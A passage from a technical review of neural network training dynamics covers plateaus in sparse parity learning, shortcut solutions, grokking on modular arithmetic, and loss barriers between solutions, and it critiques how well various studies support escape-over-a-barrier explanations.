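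Baherwani and colleagues obtained similar results on a task made of 16 parities, each with three relevant bits out of 16. The loss fell in jumps as the network learned the parities one at a time, in an order that varied with the seed. When they biased the attention towards the right bits, the network learned the task smoothly and almost at once, so finding the bits was the slow step. More heads gave a lower final loss, even when each head was only one number wide. They hypothesise that each head searches independently. Parities with about half the bits relevant were the hardest to learn, which fits the number of possible sets, since there are 12,870 ways to choose eight bits out of 16 but only 560 ways to choose three.

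Random initial weights could produce both of Dong's signatures, the scatter in waiting times and the effect of the number of heads, without minibatch noise, so neither proves that the randomness arises during training. Suppose the initial weights of each head fix how long it would take to find the solution, and that these times vary widely. The network's wait is then the shortest of them. If the times are independent and can be very short, the shortest of many follows nearly an exponential distribution, with a mean inversely proportional to the number of heads.

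Dong attributes the difference between the experiments and those of Barak and colleagues to batch size, arguing that chance dominates when batches are much smaller than $n^k$. Batch size cannot be the whole explanation, because the experiments on network width used batches of 128, with $n^k$ between 27,000 and 125,000, and still showed no sign of a parallel search. The relevant quantity is the number of examples the weights average over while they move, which also depends on the learning rate and the length of the plateau.

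### The shortcut that replaced the sum

In the summed task, networks learned the four-part version faster than the three-part one. This was puzzling at first, because if every added part makes the joint search harder, the wait should keep growing with $K$. Dong first suspected a metastable intermediate state in which the network computes a partial sum, but none of eight runs showed one.

The cause was an algebraic identity. Suppose $K = 3$ and the sequence begins 5, 7, 11. If the next two numbers are both sums, they are 23 and then $7 + 11 + 23 = 41$. But 41 is also $2 \times 23 - 5$. Whenever two sums come in a row,

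$$s_t = 2s_{t-1} - s_{t-K-1} \pmod{64}$$

so a network can get the answer by attending to two positions, whatever $K$ is. The shortcut fails if the number just before is not itself a sum, whereas the true rule still works.

Dong therefore scored the networks separately on the positions where the shortcut fails. With two parts, the ratio of accuracy there to accuracy where the shortcut works was 0.94, so those networks had learned the true sum. The ratio was 0.11 with three parts and 0.03 with four, which left accuracy at chance, so these networks had learned the shortcut. The identity also explains the waiting times, because the shortcut needs two parts at every $K$. The waits for two to six parts were 300, 1,738, 1,175, 938 and 962 steps, so they stopped growing where the probe showed the change from the true sum to the shortcut.

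Dong withdrew the measurements with three or more parts as evidence of how much each part lengthens the wait. Those measurements had implied that a third part makes the wait 5.8 times as long, but this figure compares the wait for a shortcut with the wait for a true sum. A later passage of the same paper still uses the figure for comparison. The hardest settings in the waiting-time and head-count experiments were also nominally three-part sums, so those results concern the formation of a two-part shortcut, in a task for which nobody has proved that partial solutions earn no credit.

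The mistake is informative in its own right, because it shows two mechanisms competing for the same task. If two ways out of a state have constant rates $r_1$ and $r_2$, the first comes earlier with probability

$$\frac{r_1}{r_1 + r_2}$$

A shortcut that forms eleven times as fast as the true solution would form first in 92 per cent of runs. Accuracy matters only later, because training cannot select between two solutions before the network has formed either. With two parts, the true sum and the shortcut need the same number of positions, and the networks learned the true sum, which always works. With three or more parts, the shortcut needed fewer positions.

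A network can also end up with the mechanism that is easier to learn for reasons other than chance. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analysed a two-bit parity in which a third bit agrees with the answer in all but a small fraction of examples. Using that bit alone reduces the loss, so its weight grows exponentially fast. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that, when exceptions are rare enough, the network ends up almost always right where the third bit agrees with the answer and almost always wrong where it does not, even after enough training to have learned the parity if the third bit had been uninformative. Once the network uses the third bit to classify most examples confidently, their gradients shrink, which leaves little signal for learning the parity. If exceptions make up a constant share of the data, preliminary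 simulations suggest that the network eventually learns the parity as well, while a separate group of neurons keeps the shortcut.

### Counting the missing parts

Dong's next experiment used a task without such identities. Sequences of random bits contain occasional queries, and the answer to a query is the parity of $K$ bits from a small window of preceding positions. The queries are far enough apart that no answer falls inside another query's window. This makes the task a true sparse parity, so a partial solution gets no credit.

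Dong taught networks some of the parts in advance, one at a time, and timed how long they took to complete the circuit. While they did so, 30 per cent of the queries still tested the parts already taught, so that the networks would not forget them. With three parts missing, the median time was 4,550 steps for a three-part circuit, 6,225 for a four-part circuit and 5,412 for a five-part circuit. With four parts missing, circuits of different sizes also took similar times. When networks started with no parts, the time grew about thirteenfold over the sizes tested. The time therefore seems to depend on how many parts are missing and hardly at all on how many the network has already learned.

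The measurement is rough and could miss a severalfold difference, because each combination had 8 to 16 seeds and the 95 per cent intervals of all three medians include every value from 1,275 to 8,050 steps. The practice queries also interfered with learning in networks that had one part, but without the queries, networks with many parts began to lose those parts. After Dong chose the cleaner procedure for each case, the medians for circuits with few parts missing still differed by a factor of up to 1.86.

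Even if the waits are exactly equal, this does not single out escape over a barrier. A network that already computes the parity of $s$ relevant bits has only a parity of $m = K - s$ bits left to find, and any method of search then faces the smaller problem. Steady amplification gives the same result. In a simplified attention model that Dong analyses, the attention $a$ on each missing position grows at a rate proportional to the product of the attention on all the required positions. Those already in place contribute a factor close to 1, so

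$$\frac{da}{dt} = c\,a^{m}, \qquad t \approx \frac{1}{(m-1)\,c\,a_0^{\,m-1}}$$

If attention starts evenly spread over $n$ positions, $a_0$ is $1/n$ and the wait grows as $n^{m-1}$. This growth rate depends only on the number of missing parts, and the equation has no noise term.

Trial and error fits slightly less well. The window in this experiment had five positions, so the three missing bits of the three-part circuit could lie in ten different sets of positions. The five-part circuit with two parts built had only one possible arrangement left. A search confined to the window should have finished sooner for the five-part circuit, but the medians show no such difference. The number of wrong alternatives does matter somehow, though. When Dong widened the window from five positions to six, one more missing part multiplied the time needed by 3.9 instead of 2.1, measured where many parts were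 missing.

### Barrier, blind search or steady growth

If a run escapes over a barrier, its waiting time must be memoryless, and Dong presents this as a test that the theory could have failed. A random search of a flat region also passes the test. If noise moves the parameters around a large flat region with a small exit, their position soon stops depending on where they started, and the chance of finding the exit in the next thousand steps stays the same however long the search has lasted.

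Sparse parity looks more like a flat region of the loss than a barrier. A barrier requires a force that pulls the network back, and the short proof shows that the average gradient exerts no such force on a partial solution. In Freidlin and Wentzell's theory, a path of length $\ell$ that takes time $t$ has an action of $\ell^2/4t$ when there is no drift. This approaches zero as $t$ grows, so the quasi-potential is zero. Weight decay could pull the network back, but at Dong's settings it shrinks a weight by only about 2.5 per cent in 5,000 steps.

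Dong derives a barrier by multiplying the probabilities $p$ that each of the $K$ parts falls into place at the same moment. The product is $p^K = e^{-\beta K}$, with $\beta = \ln(1/p)$, so the wait grows exponentially with the number of parts, as it should. But $p$ may be small simply because most positions are wrong, even if there is no slope to climb. A barrier in Kramers' sense also makes the wait grow exponentially with $1/T$, which these experiments do not establish.

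An experiment on the parity task could separate the explanations. A researcher would start many runs from one checkpoint in the middle of the plateau and repeat this at several noise strengths, keeping the learning rate fixed. They could also shift one head's attention partway towards a relevant bit and see what training does to it.

| Measurement | Escape over a barrier | Blind search on flat ground | Steady amplification |
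|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of one network, different data | Waits scatter, CV about 1 | Waits scatter, CV about 1 | Waits agree |
| Halve the noise $T$ | Wait multiplies by about $e^{\Delta U/T}$ | Wait doubles | Mean wait hardly changes |
| Shift attention towards one relevant bit | Attention moves back | Attention wanders without returning | Attention keeps growing |

Changing the batch size under Adam would not work here. The gradient on the plateau is nearly all noise, and Adam rescales it, so a larger batch leaves the steps about as large and as random as before. The experiment needs plain SGD, or noise added directly to the weights.

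The evidence on noise is mixed. Dong cites earlier work in which the shape parameter was about 80 when every step used all the data and approached 1 with minibatches. The circuits evidently formed without minibatch noise, and at nearly the same time in each run, which would not happen if they had to cross a barrier or be found by blind search. However, a fixed data set contains accidental correlations, so partial solutions may have earned a little credit. *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025) reports that moderate added noise reduces the number of examples a network needs to learn sparse parity, but it does not measure waiting times. Dong's added-noise experiment is also inconclusive. At the best temperature, the added noise was about six times the estimated native noise, so a wait inversely proportional to the total noise, as in a blind search, would have fallen by 86 per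 cent, and a high barrier would have given a larger drop. The actual drop was at most 41 per cent, but the noise may have hidden part of the effect by damaging circuits as they formed.

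## Grokking on modular arithmetic

In the parity tasks, the loss stays at chance level until the network learns the task, whereas in grokking the network fits its training data long before the switch. Only its error on new examples falls at the switch.

The usual task is modular addition, the clock-face sums that Zhong and colleagues' networks learned. A clock with $p = 97$ hours has only $97^2 = 9{,}409$ such sums, so an experimenter can train a network on a random share of them and test it on the rest. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) described the effect in *Grokking*, where they trained small transformers on tables of this kind. In their best-known run, on modular division, the network answered nearly all the training questions correctly within about 1,000 steps but needed close to a million to do the same on the held-out questions. Later experimenters shortened the delay to a few thousand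 steps, mostly with strong weight decay, and could then repeat the experiment hundreds of times.

### A circuit that grows during the plateau

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, took apart a one-layer transformer that had learned to add modulo 113. The network turns each number $a$ into angles $2\pi k a/p$ for a few frequencies $k$, combines the angles of the two inputs with the school formulas for the sine and cosine of a sum, and gives each candidate answer $c$ a score close to

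$$\sum_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{p}\right)$$

Every cosine equals 1 at the right answer, but with the single frequency $k = 1$, the neighbouring answers would still score 0.998. This network used five frequencies, and a wrong answer rarely scores well at several frequencies at once.

Knowing the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues could measure the circuit separately. They calculated a *restricted loss* by keeping only those frequencies in the output, which shows how well the circuit would do alone. They also calculated an *excluded loss* on the training questions by removing those frequencies, which shows how well the network would do from memory. The network memorised its training data in about 1,400 epochs. Over the next 8,000, the ordinary training and test losses hardly changed, but the restricted loss fell and the excluded loss rose. The circuit was already forming, but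 large scores from the memorised solution still outweighed its answers to new questions. Weight decay then removed the memorised part, and the test loss dropped.

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) found the same slow growth in five more networks in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*. They scored how closely the ten strongest directions in a network's internal activity followed waves of this kind, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score rose from about 0.25 just after memorisation to about 0.62 when the network generalised. A late checkpoint on the plateau is therefore closer to the switch than an early one, which is hard to reconcile with memoryless waiting. However, Nanda and colleagues' two measures require the frequencies of the finished circuit, so they can only be calculated after the circuit has formed.

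### Whether a barrier separates the two solutions

In a first-order transition, such as freezing, two distinct states can each persist under the same conditions, separated by a barrier. Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel argued in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (2023) that grokking is a transition of this kind. They calculated the typical state of wide two-layer networks, including one that learns modular addition, after noisy training has settled. Past the transition, some neurons carry features of the rule while others remain as they were, much as ice and water coexist at the melting point. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that Rubin and colleagues' potential has one minimum for memorising and another for generalising, and that their simulations showed hysteresis.

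A calculation for networks at equilibrium can show which state is favoured, but not how long a network takes to reach it. Predicting that time would require knowing the barrier and the noise along the path that training follows.

Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025) looked for a barrier directly in *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* They treated the training loss as energy and estimated the Boltzmann entropy, which is the logarithm of the number of parameter settings with a given training loss and test accuracy. A bottleneck on the way to generalising networks would make the entropy dip at intermediate test accuracy, but they found no dip in transformers trained on arithmetic. *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026) summarises the result by saying that generalising solutions occupy a much larger volume than memorising ones, yet ordinary training stays among the memorising ones for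 a long time. Zhang and colleagues compare this to glass, which forms when a liquid cools too fast to crystallise and then relaxes very slowly.

This count is an average over the whole parameter space, so it could miss a barrier on the optimiser's path, but it still removes one reason to expect a barrier. *An Exploratory Replica-Overlap Probe of the Grokking Transition* (2026) also reports evidence against a barrier, since the test-loss barriers between disturbed and undisturbed copies of a network on the plateau shrank towards zero. But that experiment compared two runs of the same kind, so a barrier could still exist between memorising and generalising.

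### Grokking without minibatch noise

Networks can grok without minibatch noise, which Ersoy and Wiesner proposed as the driver of grokking. In *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, Kataria (2026) trained networks with AdamW for up to 150,000 steps, using all the training data at every step. The runs covered 384 combinations of task, width, share of the data used for training, learning rate and weight decay. Of the 356 runs that did not diverge, 297 grokked. Minibatch noise could still affect the timing of grokking where it is present.

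Kataria repeated ten of the combinations with five seeds each. The median coefficient of variation (CV) of the time to generalise was about 8 per cent, far below the value of 1 that memoryless escape requires. Five memoryless waits would show a CV of 8 per cent or less fewer than once in 10,000 attempts. (Kataria gives 18 per cent as the largest value, but the published results include a very fast combination at 68 per cent, with a mean time of only 350 steps.)

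Without minibatch noise, the seeds can differ only in their starting weights and training questions, so the small CV shows only that the length of the plateau depends little on those. Testing for memoryless escape in the usual sense requires noise during training, which two sets of runs include.

Luo, Gagné and colleagues (2026), in *A Stochastic-Geometric Theory of Scaling Laws in Grokking*, trained networks with batches of 100 and ten seeds per task. The delay between memorising and generalising had a coefficient of variation (CV) of about 0.04 for addition modulo 127 and about 0.09 for combining two rearrangements of five objects. Timing varied more across the five networks in which Truong and colleagues followed the growing circuit, which were trained with batches of 512 on only a fifth of the questions. These networks generalised after 9,200 to 26,500 steps, with a CV of 0.49. Even these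 times do not look memoryless, because five memoryless waits with the same average would all last at least 9,200 steps only about 4 per cent of the time.

Kataria also fitted a Weibull distribution to all 356 runs together. A shape of 1 means memoryless waiting, and a larger shape means that the chance of switching rises as the wait goes on. The fitted shape was 1.4, which corresponds to a CV of about 0.72 and so seems much closer to memoryless waiting than the repeated runs do. But the pooled fit compares networks trained under different settings, so the formula's errors about those settings add to the scatter. Kataria attributes only 1 to 2 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of the switching time to differences in starting weights. If each network switched at a nearly fixed time that the formula predicted imperfectly, the pooled runs would give the same shape, so the value of 1.4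 is no evidence that any single network waits at random. It also doesn't support Kataria's reading that a network speeds up once its transition has begun.

The formula itself is a power law for the step at which the network generalises:

$$T_{\text{grok}} \propto \frac{1}{D^{2.04}\;\lambda^{0.64}\;\eta^{0.50}\;H^{0.27}}$$

Here $H$ is the width of the network, $D$ the share of questions used for training, $\eta$ the learning rate and $\lambda$ the weight decay. Doubling the training data cuts the time by about three quarters, while doubling the width cuts it by only 17 per cent. Kataria tested a version of the formula with interactions between the settings by leaving out all runs at one value of a setting and predicting their times from the other runs. The predictions were typically off by a factor of 1.4 to 1.6.

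Weight decay also affected whether a network grokked within the limit. Nearly all networks did at a weight decay of 1 or more, but fewer than 60 per cent did at 0.1. Kataria conjectures that the memorised solution is stable below a critical weight decay and unstable above it. That would make the boundary resemble a fold, but some of the runs that did not grok may only have been slow. Training generalising networks further at low weight decay would help to test the conjecture by showing whether any go back to memorising.

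### A norm that decays to a threshold

If noise does not end the plateau, a steady drift might. Once a network has fitted its data, the gradient is small and weight decay becomes a major influence on the parameters. Plain SGD with weight decay then multiplies every parameter by about $1 - \eta\lambda$ at each step. The squared norm $V$, the sum of the squares of all parameters, shrinks accordingly:

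$$V_t = V_{\text{mem}}\, e^{-2\eta\lambda t}$$

where $V_{\text{mem}}$ is its value at memorisation and $t$ counts the steps since then. Suppose that the network generalises when $V$ reaches a threshold $V_\star$. Solving for the time gives the law that the group behind the entropy study proposed a month later. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, write it as

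$$T_{\text{grok}} - T_{\text{mem}} \approx \frac{1}{2\kappa\,\eta\lambda}\,\ln\frac{V_{\text{mem}}}{V_\star}$$

The factor $\kappa$ corrects for AdamW, whose rescaled gradient steps keep adding to the norm while weight decay reduces it. Truong and colleagues measured a $\kappa$ of about 0.25, so the norm shrinks at roughly a quarter of the rate expected for plain SGD. They could not derive this value from the optimiser's settings.

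The main setting was a one-layer transformer with about 220,000 parameters, trained on 40 per cent of the additions modulo 97, with all the training data used at every step. The learning rate was 0.001 and the weight decay was 1. With $V_{\text{mem}} = 11{,}800$, $V_\star = 2{,}501$ and $\kappa = 0.252$, $\ln(V_{\text{mem}}/V_\star)$ is 1.55 and the predicted delay is $1.55/0.000504$, or about 3,080 steps. The networks memorised at around step 200 and generalised at around step 3,000, so the measured delay was about 2,800 steps. This agreement does not test the prediction, because the constants come from the same setting.

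The test came from 26 runs with other learning rates and weight decays, whose delays spanned a factor of 41. The mean error was 17.7 per cent, about the same as the scatter between seeds in the main setting. A simple rescaling shows where most of that accuracy comes from. Dividing the 3,080 steps by the change in $\eta\lambda$ assumes that every network memorises at the same norm:

| Learning rate | Weight decay | Main setting, rescaled | Median step at generalisation | Error of the full law |
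|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1 | 30,800 | 35,600 | 10.4% |
| 0.0005 | 1 | 6,160 | 7,000 | 15.1% |
| 0.002 | 1 | 1,540 | 1,700 | 13.9% |
| 0.001 | 2 | 1,540 | 1,400 | 15.2% |
| 0.001 | 0.5 | 6,160 | 7,700 | 30.6% |
| 0.001 | 0.097 | 31,800 | 45,550 | 17.8% |

Over all nine settings, this cruder rule misses the medians by about 21 per cent on average, so using the measured norm improves the forecast only a little. Any process whose speed is proportional to $\eta\lambda$ would have passed most of the test. The result still counts against noise-driven barrier crossing, because the escape time would then depend exponentially on the learning rate.

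The law needs a good deal of information in advance. Truong and colleagues set $V_\star$ to the median squared norm at which test accuracy passed 50 per cent in ten calibration runs, so they had to observe the switch in those runs before they could predict it in other runs. Each new run also has to reach memorisation before its $V_{\text{mem}}$ is known. Adding networks without attention raised the mean error only to 18.0 per cent, but four of the ten calibration runs already used such networks. The constants transferred less well to other moduli, with an error of 69.5 per cent at $p = 53$.

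The amount of training data enters the formula only through $V_\star$ and $V_{\text{mem}}$, although it had the steepest exponent in Kataria's sweep. Two of Kataria's repeated combinations have the same product $\eta\lambda = 0.0003$, but one used half the questions for training and took 13,120 steps on average, while the other used 97 per cent and took 1,060. The two combinations also differed in task and width, but these mattered far less in the sweep. Kataria's exponents for the learning rate and weight decay, 0.50 and 0.64, are also well below the 1 that the law implies.

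More data can even remove the plateau. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, treat grokking as a race between memorising and generalising. They measured how long small transformers of many sizes took to learn modular division, and how long they took to memorise an equal amount of random answers. Small models generalised without delay, even when they had room to memorise the whole training set, because they memorised slowly. A consistent delay appeared at roughly the size where memorising became faster. Larger primes mean more data, and the fitted curves predicted that no model size would grok consistently for primes above about 168. At 197 and 199, none of the sizes they tried showed a delay in all ten seeds. A network thus passes through the memorised state when memorising is faster, just as the transformers in Dong's experiments took the shortcut that formed first.

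### Why shrinking the weights is not enough

Truong and colleagues intervened in six networks at the moment of memorisation. In three, they rescaled the parameters after every step to keep the norm fixed, and in the other three they switched off weight decay. None of the six generalised within 30,000 steps, about ten times the usual delay. Three networks trained without intervention all grokked.

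Freezing the norm cancels weight decay almost exactly, because weight decay in AdamW shrinks all parameters by the same factor and the rescaling immediately undoes this. The two interventions are therefore similar, and the six runs together show that grokking in this setting needs weight decay, but they do not show that the norm is what matters.

Another intervention suggests that $V$ does not determine the delay, at least by itself. In three networks, Truong and colleagues multiplied all parameters by 0.9 at memorisation, which lowers $V$ by 19 per cent. According to the law, this should have shortened the delay by $\ln(1/0.81)/0.000504$, or about 420 steps. The median change was an increase of 80 steps, with a 95 per cent interval from a decrease of 353 to an increase of 419. The predicted decrease lies just outside that interval, though three runs are too few to settle the matter.

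The failure occurs because, in the networks that Truong and colleagues consider, multiplying all the parameters by one factor multiplies all the answer scores by roughly a common factor, so the highest score stays the highest. To answer differently, the network has to change the direction of its parameter vector. This direction turned by about 47 degrees between memorisation and generalisation in the runs that grokked, but stopped at around 12 degrees in the six that failed. It also took about four times as long to settle as the norm. Truong and colleagues therefore require both a low enough norm and a large enough turn. The norm may serve in the law mainly as a measure of time, because weight decay drives both the fall in norm and the turn.

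### Accounts that keep the noise

Several papers describe grokking as a random process even so. Luo and colleagues model Adam as a diffusion and calculate the mean time it takes the norm to shrink from its value at memorisation, $\rho_M$, to its value at generalisation, $\rho_G$. For batch size $b$, the main terms of their result are

$$\tau \approx \frac{s}{\eta\lambda}\,\ln\frac{\rho_M}{\rho_G} + \frac{c_1}{b\lambda} + \frac{c_2}{\lambda^2}$$

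where $s$, $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend on the task and, weakly, on the batch size. The leading term is the drift law again. Noise adds corrections and changes the speed $1/s$ slightly, but the formula contains no exponential of a barrier, and the small scatter across their seeds agrees with that. Their theory assumes a small learning rate and large batches, so stronger noise might behave differently.

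Their measurements also suggest that the shrinking norm consists mostly of random starting values. Each network begins with two tables that assign 256 random numbers to every input symbol, all drawn from a standard normal distribution. For the task with rearrangements, which has 120 symbols, the expected squared norm of the tables is $2 \times 120 \times 256 = 61{,}440$. The measured squared norm of the whole network at the start was about 61,600, so nearly all of it came from these tables. It had fallen to about 34,400 by the time the network had memorised, and much of the later decline is probably the loss of what was left of the random values. The transformers behind the delay law show a similar pattern. Their squared norm at memorisation rises by about 114 each time the modulus increases by one, and each number has a vector of 128 values. Starting the tables with smaller values should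 therefore shorten the delay, which would be easy to check.

*How to explain grokking* (2024) gives an older account, in which the network's weights move at random through the region of zero training loss until they reach a wide valley where the network generalises. A random walk takes time proportional to the square of the distance, so the delay should be roughly the square of the time to memorise. This fits Power and colleagues' run, where memorising took a thousand steps and generalising took a million. But in the main setting of the delay law, memorising took about 200 steps, which predicts a delay of about 40,000 steps, more than ten times the measured one. Training in that setting was also full-batch, so there was no minibatch noise to drive such a walk.

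*Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) calls grokking an escape from a metastable regime. It proposes that a measure of how much the order of training steps matters grows gradually during the plateau until it reaches a critical level, which triggers generalisation. This mechanism is a drift to a threshold, even though the paper calls it an escape.

*Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) comes closer to an escape law, with a waiting time modelled on the rate of a chemical reaction. But its exponent contains the difference in free energy between the memorising and generalising states, whereas Kramers' law depends on the height of the barrier between them. The analysis also uses only the 168 runs that grokked, about a third of the total. Excluding the runs that had not yet grokked makes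 a slow process look faster and more regular than it is.

### Entropy as a forecast

In their spectral-entropy study, Truong and colleagues looked for a warning sign in the network's internal activity rather than its parameters. They recorded the activity in the last layer before the output for 512 inputs and calculated the share $p_k$ of its variance along each of $d$ independent directions. The normalised spectral entropy is

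$$\tilde H = -\frac{1}{\ln d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} p_k \ln p_k$$

The measure is 1 if the activity spreads evenly over all directions and 0 if it lies along a single one. Over ten runs, the measure fell from about 0.78 at the start to about 0.61 when the network generalised, at step 14,360 on average.

These runs are a problem for the drift law. The norm rose and then levelled off, although they used the same modulus, learning rate and weight decay as the main setting of the delay law. According to Truong and colleagues' later paper, a network whose norm does not fall after memorisation should show no delay, yet these networks had delays of thousands of steps. Smaller random starting values might explain why the norm rose, but the claim that every delay needs a falling norm would still fail. Zhang and colleagues also reported an optimiser that finds generalising networks with a large norm and no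 grokking delay. Something other than a decaying norm clearly changed slowly along the plateau in the entropy runs.

In Truong and colleagues' experiments, networks generalised at entropies between 0.584 and 0.654, with an average of 0.609. They describe this average as a critical threshold that every run crosses before it generalises, but some networks generalised while still above it. The reported warning of 1,020 steps refers to a different event, a drop in entropy of more than 0.05 within five measurements.

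To forecast the switch, they fitted the remaining time as a constant multiplied by $(\tilde H - 0.609)^{1.65}$. The reported error of 4.1 per cent is for forecasts made immediately before the switch. They measured the entropy every 200 steps, so always predicting an immediate switch would have given an error of only about 1.4 per cent at that point in a run of average length. Earlier in the run, the 95 per cent interval is about 6,000 steps either way. The published uncertainty in the average switching time suggests that the ten switching times spread over about 8,000 steps either way, so forecasts from the entropy are only modestly more precise than quoting the average.

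There is some evidence that the entropy affects when networks generalise. When Truong and colleagues mixed 10 per cent of another example's activity into each example during training, which keeps the entropy high, the networks generalised about 5,000 steps later. When they also kept the norm on its usual course, the delay grew by about 8,300 steps, and 28 of 30 networks still generalised. However, mixing examples also makes the training task harder, which alone could slow a network down.

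A low entropy does not guarantee that a network will generalise. Truong and colleagues trained a network without attention on arithmetic modulo 41, and its entropy fell from 0.76 to 0.15, far below the supposed threshold. Its test accuracy stayed near zero for all 80,000 steps, while a transformer on the same task generalised at step 1,600. They suggest that networks without attention tend not to form Fourier circuits, but such networks grokked in Kataria's sweep, in Luo and colleagues' runs and in the tests of the delay law. Entropy measures how concentrated the activity is, regardless of which directions it is concentrated in. In the failed network, the main directions had almost no correlation with the waves that solve the task, so a monitor that followed entropy alone would have wrongly predicted that the network would generalise.

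## Switches between two working solutions and the barriers between them

A grokking network leaves a solution that fails on new questions, but networks can also switch between solutions that do the training task about equally well. In the grammar experiment, some runs went back and forth between the two rules while the training loss stayed steady. When two solutions have nearly equal losses, the drift pushes the network only weakly from one to the other, so escape by noise is a plausible explanation for these switches. Such an escape would require a barrier between the two solutions, and researchers have tried to measure one.

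### Measuring the height of a path

Two trained copies of a network are two points, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, in parameter space. The simplest measurement mixes their parameters in varying proportions and records the loss of each mixture. The barrier on this straight line is the largest amount by which the loss exceeds a weighted average of the losses at the two ends:

$$\max_{0\le\alpha\le1}\Big[L\big(\alpha\theta_1+(1-\alpha)\theta_2\big)-\alpha L(\theta_1)-(1-\alpha)L(\theta_2)\Big]$$

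Escape theory needs the height of the lowest pass instead. Every path from one network to the other has a highest point, and the pass is the lowest of these highest points:

$$L_s=\min_{\text{paths}}\;\max_{\theta\,\in\,\text{path}}L(\theta)$$

Nobody can search every path through a million dimensions, but a given path can be improved. Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, borrowed a method that chemists use for molecules. They placed a chain of networks along the straight line between two solutions, moved each network downhill at right angles to the chain, and inserted more wherever the loss between neighbours was still high. Finding one path took about as much computation as training the network once. The highest loss on the finished path is an upper bound on $L_s$, because another path may have a lower maximum.

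Draxler and colleagues trained ten separate copies of each of several image classifiers and connected the copies by paths through parameter space. For a 100-layer network that sorts small photographs into ten classes, the training loss averaged 0.0005 at the ends of the paths and 0.0026 at their highest points, while the test error rose only from 4.9 to 5.1 per cent. For a network with a single convolutional layer, the loss rose from 0.54 to 0.64. They concluded that the solutions of large networks form one connected region of low loss.

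Huang and Deng cite a proof by Quynh Nguyen that, in networks with piecewise-linear activations and enough spare parameters, the set of parameters with loss below any given value is connected. Two solutions can therefore be joined by a path along which the loss never has to rise above the higher of their two losses. In the theorem, these sets also extend to infinity, which is impossible once weight decay penalises large parameters. The theorem therefore does not rule out the traps that weight decay creates in linear networks.

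Whether a path has "essentially no barriers" also depends on how one measures height. A path can be nearly flat in absolute terms and still be very hard for minibatch noise to cross. If the noise shrinks in proportion to the loss, as Mori and colleagues found late in training, the wait depends on the ratio of the loss at the pass to the loss at the bottom. That ratio was about 4.8 in the 100-layer network and only 1.2 in the shallow one. With the exponent $B/\eta h$ set to 10 for both, the wait would contain a factor of about 6.5 million in the deep network and 5 in the shallow one. The true ratios may be smaller, since the losses at both passes are upper bounds.

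### Separate basins for separate strategies

For some years, even the straight lines between trained networks seemed to have few barriers. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) review this earlier work, nearly all of it on image classification, in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*. Networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained model usually had low loss all along the line between them, a property called linear mode connectivity. Networks trained from scratch often did not. Researchers removed many of these barriers by reordering one network's hidden neurons, along with their connections, to match the other's. This reordering changes the network's parameters but not what it computes.

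Juneja and colleagues got a different result with language models, using the copies of BERT that McCoy and colleagues had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies all started from the same pretrained model and differed only in the order of the data and the initial weights of the output layer. The five that did best on pairs with swapped words were well connected to one another, as were the five that did worst, but lines between the two groups crossed a barrier. The barriers appeared in the loss on ordinary sentences, where the two groups score almost the same. Grouping the copies by the barriers between them was a far better predictor of each copy's strategy than the sharpness of its minimum.

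Juneja and colleagues also followed classifiers as they were fine-tuned on another task, to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. In the poorer group, models near the edge sometimes moved towards the better group, while models near the centre became more firmly part of their own. The researchers conclude that the basins trap training. That may be right, but the crossings look more like drift than memoryless escape, in which a model's starting position would not predict whether it leaves.

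With artificial data, researchers can control which strategy a network uses. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2022), Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues added a small box to each photograph, whose position indicated the correct label. Networks trained with the box relied on it, and networks trained without it used the picture. Lubana and colleagues call two networks mechanistically similar if they are unaffected by the same changes to the input. Because this definition concerns behaviour, two networks could meet it even if their internal computations differ.

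On photographs with the box, both kinds of network did well, but the straight line between them crossed a barrier even after their neurons were matched. A simple curve avoided it. Lubana and colleagues conjecture that if a barrier remains on the straight line between two solutions after allowing for such symmetries, the solutions must use different mechanisms. The converse has exceptions, so a straight line without a barrier does not prove that two networks work the same way.

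The barrier matters when a developer tries to correct a network. Lubana and colleagues took networks for which 60 per cent of the training photographs had contained the box, and fine-tuned them on 2,500 photographs without it. They then tested them on photographs where the box indicated one class and the picture showed another. After fine-tuning at a small learning rate, the networks still chose the class indicated by the box 90 per cent of the time. Another method reduced this to 9 per cent, about chance level. It pushed the parameters across a barrier on the straight line between the old and new solutions, and made the network's internal responses to photographs with and without the box more alike. In a related experiment, ordinary fine-tuning at a large learning rate also changed the mechanism. This resembles the effect of a higher temperature, but larger steps also move the parameters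 further in the same number of epochs.

### Why a flat path may go unused

A two-neuron network shows how a curve can avoid a barrier that blocks the straight line. Let the output be $(a_1b_1+a_2b_2)\,x$ and the correct answer $x$, so that the loss is $(a_1b_1+a_2b_2-1)^2$. One solution has $a_1=b_1=1$ and another has $a_1=b_1=-1$, with the second neuron at zero in both. Halfway along the straight line all the weights are zero and the loss is 1. But the second neuron can take over while the first changes sign:

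$$a_1=b_1=\cos\phi,\qquad a_2=b_2=\sin\phi,\qquad 0\le\phi\le\pi$$

Since $\cos^2\phi+\sin^2\phi=1$, the loss is zero along the whole path. If the network had only the first neuron, $a_1$ would have to pass through zero on any path, so every path would cross the barrier of 1. Draxler and colleagues describe the same effect in a network that computes the parity of two bits. Its two hidden neurons cannot swap roles without causing an error unless there is a spare third neuron to replace one of them.

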